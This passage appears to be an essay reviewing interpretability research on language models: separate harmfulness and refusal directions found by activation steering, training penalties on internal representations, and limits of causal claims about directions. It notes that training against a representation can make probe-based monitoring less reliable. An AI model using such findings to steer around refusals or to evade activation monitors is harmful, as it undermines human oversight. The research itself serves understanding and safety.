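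In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues distinguished harmfulness from refusal using harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the chat format's closing markers, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. A difference of means at the last token of the request gave a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

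Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a test of refusal alone would not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal direction usually left it at "No". They conclude that only the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment of the request.

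The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, but the one for the refusal direction is ambiguous. A reader commented on the forum post for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by making the model produce words associated with refusal. If so, steering would favor "No" whatever the model's judgment was. Asking whether the request is safe would help check this, because "No" would then mean that the request is harmful.

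### Can internal representations supply what is missing?

When a task leaves several solutions open, Fel and colleagues propose using the model's internal representations to choose between them. If $R(\theta)$ is the task loss for parameters $\theta$, and $\omega(\theta)$ measures how strongly the model violates an additional rule, they look for

$$\min_\theta R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \omega(\theta) \le \varepsilon.$$

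The rule can concern expression (which concepts appear in the model's outputs or activations) or reliance (which concepts affect its decision). The distinction matters because a model has to recognize harmfulness to refuse a harmful request, but its answer shouldn't contain harmful content. A résumé screener can represent an applicant's gender as long as its score doesn't depend on it. The résumé alone doesn't show whether the score depends on gender, so Fel and colleagues measure reliance inside the model.

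Training against a representation can make it harder to monitor. In the runs Fel and colleagues evaluated, the original probe remained largely reliable when training didn't send gradients through its score. When it did, refitting a linear probe recovered the concept in most settings.

Joshi and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a direction can control a model's behavior without representing what its name suggests. If changing an activation changes refusal on the tested prompts, this is evidence only about that intervention on those prompts. It does not show that the activation is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new kinds of prompts. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetized. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis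 of that data can show which of them a direction represents.

The bird classifier partly supports both positions. The training labels left open whether the classifier should rely on the bird or the background, and Fel and colleagues' penalty settled this. But the information missing from the training images came from paired pictures of the same birds on land and water. The internal representation made it possible to use that information in training.

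The direction could represent only the difference between the land and water scenes in the pairs, rather than "background" in general, and still produce this success. The test images would not reveal this because they use the same two kinds of background. Joshi and colleagues' caution matters if someone relies on the penalty for other backgrounds, such as city streets. Testing the classifier on birds photographed there would show whether the rule carries over.
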